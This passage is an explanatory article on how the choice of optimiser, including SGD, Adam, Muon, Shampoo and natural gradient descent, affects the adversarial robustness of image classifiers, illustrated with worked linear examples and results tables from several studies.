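Averaged over one setting of each kind of perturbation, the network trained with SGD was 3 to 16 points more accurate than the better of the other two on every dataset, though it did worse in a few comparisons at the mildest perturbations. This advantage has little practical value on its own, since all three CIFAR-10 networks were less than 1% accurate at a perturbation size of 4/255, half the usual budget.

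If Adam and RMSProp behave like sign descent, these results have the same order as the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ columns of the linear example. An ℓ1 attack would be a stronger test because it should reverse the order, but Ma and colleagues did not try one.

Their own explanation concerns directions in which the data hardly vary. For example, the points ±(3, 1) don't vary at all along (1, −3). Gradient descent never changes the weights in that direction, but each step of sign descent is along (1, 1), which has a component in that direction. The resulting change in the weights doesn't affect the training loss, but an attacker can use it. In a three-dimensional regression problem built to isolate this effect, sign descent ended with a worst-case error about 15% higher than gradient descent's.

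Most of the variation in photographs is at low frequencies, meaning gradual changes across the image. Ma and colleagues removed more than half of the frequency components from the training images with little effect on test accuracy. They then added noise to test images in one frequency band at a time. Noise in the lowest band hurt all the networks about equally, while noise in higher bands did more damage to those trained with Adam or RMSProp. This is good evidence that the choice of optimiser affects which perturbations a network is sensitive to, in roughly the directions the explanation predicts.

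Ma and colleagues also multiplied the bounds on how much each layer can amplify a change. The SGD networks had the lowest product on every dataset. On CIFAR-100, however, the three products were 40.4, 41.9 and 41.7, a difference of about 3%, while the average robust accuracies differed by 8 to 10 points. Like the Fisher eigenvalue, this product depends on the scale of the logits.

An earlier comparison, *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019), gave less consistent results. It scored CIFAR-10 networks on a scale where higher means more robust. After ordinary training, SGD with momentum scored highest against ℓ∞ attacks (0.06) and plain SGD lowest (0.02), with Adam in between (0.04). Against ℓ2 attacks, Adagrad scored highest (0.19) and SGD with momentum lowest (0.15). Momentum changes how a method combines successive gradients but leaves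 the metric unchanged, yet adding it to SGD made a larger difference against ℓ∞ attacks than switching to Adam. The optimisers in these studies also used different learning rates, so the metric may not explain the whole gap in Ma and colleagues' results.

### Adversarial training leaves less to the optimiser

Adversarial training introduces an explicit preference among classifiers, which can make the implicit bias irrelevant. The example of ±(3, 1) shows when this happens. With an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the worst perturbation lowers each score by ε‖w‖₁, so for positive weights the negative gradient points along (3 − ε, 1 − ε).

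With ε = 0.5, gradient descent tends to (5, 1) and sign descent still tends to (1, 1). Their ℓ∞ distances to the boundary are 2.67 and 2, so the choice of optimiser still affects robustness. With ε = 1.5, the loss pushes the second weight towards zero whether it is positive or negative. Both methods then tend to (1, 0), which has the largest possible distance, 3.

In *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) study this question for linear models and also run experiments on deep networks. They conclude that implicit bias, from either the optimiser or the architecture, can significantly affect robustness even when training minimises the loss on perturbed inputs.

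In the 2019 comparison, the optimisers' scores were closer together after adversarial training, at least in relative terms. They ranged from 0.22 to 0.26 for ℓ∞ and from 0.47 to 0.51 for ℓ2, and SGD or SGD with momentum did best in both cases.

### Shampoo and Muon

The norms considered so far treat the weights as one long list, but the weights of a layer form a matrix W that multiplies the layer's input. The *spectral norm* of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. A step that is small in this norm can't change the layer's output much for any input of a given length.

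The gradient matrix can be written as M = PΣVᵀ, where P and V have perpendicular columns of length one and Σ is a diagonal matrix of the nonzero singular values. The steepest step of spectral norm one is PVᵀ, which keeps the singular vectors of M and sets every nonzero singular value to one. Its gain is the sum of the singular values of M, which is the dual of the spectral norm.

For a gradient matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), the singular values are 3 and 1, and the steepest step under the spectral norm is the identity matrix. The sign step is a matrix of ones, which has spectral norm 2. The spectral step is similar to the sign step but doesn't depend on how the axes are oriented.

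Muon applies this rule to a running average of the gradients. It approximates PVᵀ with a few rounds of matrix multiplication that push the singular values towards one. In a simple version, each round replaces a singular value s with 1.5s − 0.5s³, so 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. Shampoo, an older optimiser, multiplies M on the left and right by the inverse fourth roots of running sums of MMᵀ and MᵀM. If the sums contain only the current gradient, the result is PΣ^(−1/2) Σ Σ^(−1/2)Vᵀ = PVᵀ, which is the same step.

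When the weights form a single row, as in a two-class linear classifier, the spectral norm equals the Euclidean norm, and Muon steps in the same direction as gradient descent. Any effect on robustness specific to Muon must therefore come from layers with several outputs.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, prove that weight decay (shrinking the weights slightly at each update) limits the spectral norm of each layer under Muon. If the starting weights are small, the limit is about 1/λ, where λ is the strength of the decay. They rightly present this as a stability property rather than a robustness guarantee, because their experiments use λ = 0.0005, which gives a limit of 2,000 for each layer.

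These experiments give the first substantial evidence on Muon and adversarial robustness. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy after adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, measured at the checkpoint with the best ℓ∞ robustness. The test budgets are 8/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. AdamW is a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient update.

| Network | Optimiser | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
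|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | SGD | 78.6 | 45.8 | 58.2 | 8.1 |
| | AdamW | 65.2 | 39.6 | 47.8 | 10.1 |
| | Muon | 78.0 | 43.9 | 58.6 | 10.2 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | SGD | 80.0 | 44.1 | 57.7 | 8.0 |
| | AdamW | 69.9 | 42.5 | 49.7 | 4.4 |
| | Muon | 83.2 | 46.7 | 58.1 | 4.9 |
| ViT-B (a transformer) | SGD | 64.7 | 31.0 | 50.4 | 32.6 |
| | AdamW | 17.9 | 12.1 | 11.6 | 4.5 |
| | Muon | 60.7 | 30.4 | 47.2 | 28.0 |

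Muon and SGD produce similar robustness, and neither is consistently better. On ImageNet, where training used both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks, SGD reached 22.2% accuracy under ℓ∞ attack, compared with 19.0% for Muon and 7.6% for AdamW. Yan and colleagues attribute Muon's ImageNet result partly to its sensitivity to the learning rate and call for more tuning.

AdamW ranks last in almost every comparison except against ℓ1 attacks on the smallest network. The linear theory predicts that exception for a method resembling sign descent, but the prediction fails on the other two networks. The transformer rows provide little evidence about geometry, because a network with 18% accuracy on clean images has failed to train.

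When training stops can matter more than which of these optimisers is used. A larger WideResNet trained with Muon against both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks had 47.7% accuracy under ℓ1 attack at its best checkpoint and 11.1% at the end of training. Yan and colleagues also tested sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which computes each gradient after slightly perturbing the weights to raise the loss. A WideResNet-34-10 trained with SAM against the same mix of attacks classified 40.6% of images correctly under every attack, compared with 37.9% for Muon and 37.7% for SGD. SAM needs a second backpropagation pass, and in one of their runs it took 12% longer than Muon.

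### What to expect from natural gradient descent

No one seems to have published a test of whether training with natural gradient descent or K-FAC affects a network's robustness to adversarial perturbations. The comparisons above include neither method, so for now we can only predict the effect from simple models.

Suppose a two-class linear classifier is trained with the cross-entropy loss, starting from w = 0, on two points that equal (4, 1) and (1, 1) after multiplication by their labels. At the start, both points have the same probability p of being classified correctly, so the Fisher matrix is p(1 − p)S, where S is the average of xxᵀ over the two points. The natural gradient step points along (0, 1) and raises both scores equally. The two probabilities therefore stay equal, the Fisher matrix remains a multiple of S, and w moves along (0, 1) throughout training.

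| Training rule | Direction of w | ℓ2 distance, nearest point | Distance in the data's metric, nearest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1, 1) | **1.41** | 0.53 |
| Natural gradient descent | (0, 1) | 1.00 | **1.00** |

The last column measures a perturbation δ by √(δᵀS⁻¹δ), which is closely related to the Mahalanobis distance. Natural gradient descent leaves the training points farther from the decision boundary in this metric but closer in Euclidean distance. If this carried over to deep networks, it would make them more vulnerable to the usual pixel attacks. Whether it does is very uncertain, since the Fisher matrix of a deep network changes during training in ways this example leaves out.

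Damping weakens the effect. As p approaches 1, the factor p(1 − p) goes to zero, and eventually the added term λI outweighs the Fisher matrix. The steps then follow the plain gradient, and w slowly turns towards (1, 1). The bias therefore probably depends, in practice, on the amount of damping and the length of training.

The learning rate can also affect robustness. Gunasekar and colleagues give an example with a squared loss and a single training point, x = (1, 2), with target output 1. The metric has diagonal entries 1/w₁ and 1/w₂, and training starts from w = (1, 1). With infinitely small steps, training ends at w = (0.5, 0.25). With a learning rate of 0.1, it reaches (0.6, 0.2) in one step and stops there because the loss is already zero. An ℓ2 perturbation of size 1 can change the output by up to 0.56 for the first solution and 0.63 for the second, although the metric and the data are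 the same.

Unlike sensitivity, accuracy on new inputs depends on the true weights. Suppose the new inputs have two independent coordinates with mean zero and variance 1. If the true weights are (1, 0), the mean squared error is 0.31 for (0.5, 0.25) and 0.20 for (0.6, 0.2), so the more sensitive model is more accurate. If the true weights are (0, 0.5), the errors are 0.31 and 0.45, so the less sensitive model is more accurate. *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?*, a later paper by Shun'ichi Amari and colleagues, studies how preconditioning (multiplying the gradient by a matrix) affects accuracy on new inputs.

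Gunasekar and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Wilson and others in which adaptive methods such as Adam generalised worse than SGD with momentum, even when both fitted the training data completely. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, the differences in clean accuracy were small and usually favoured the adaptive methods, so choosing an optimiser by clean accuracy alone would often have meant picking the less robust network.
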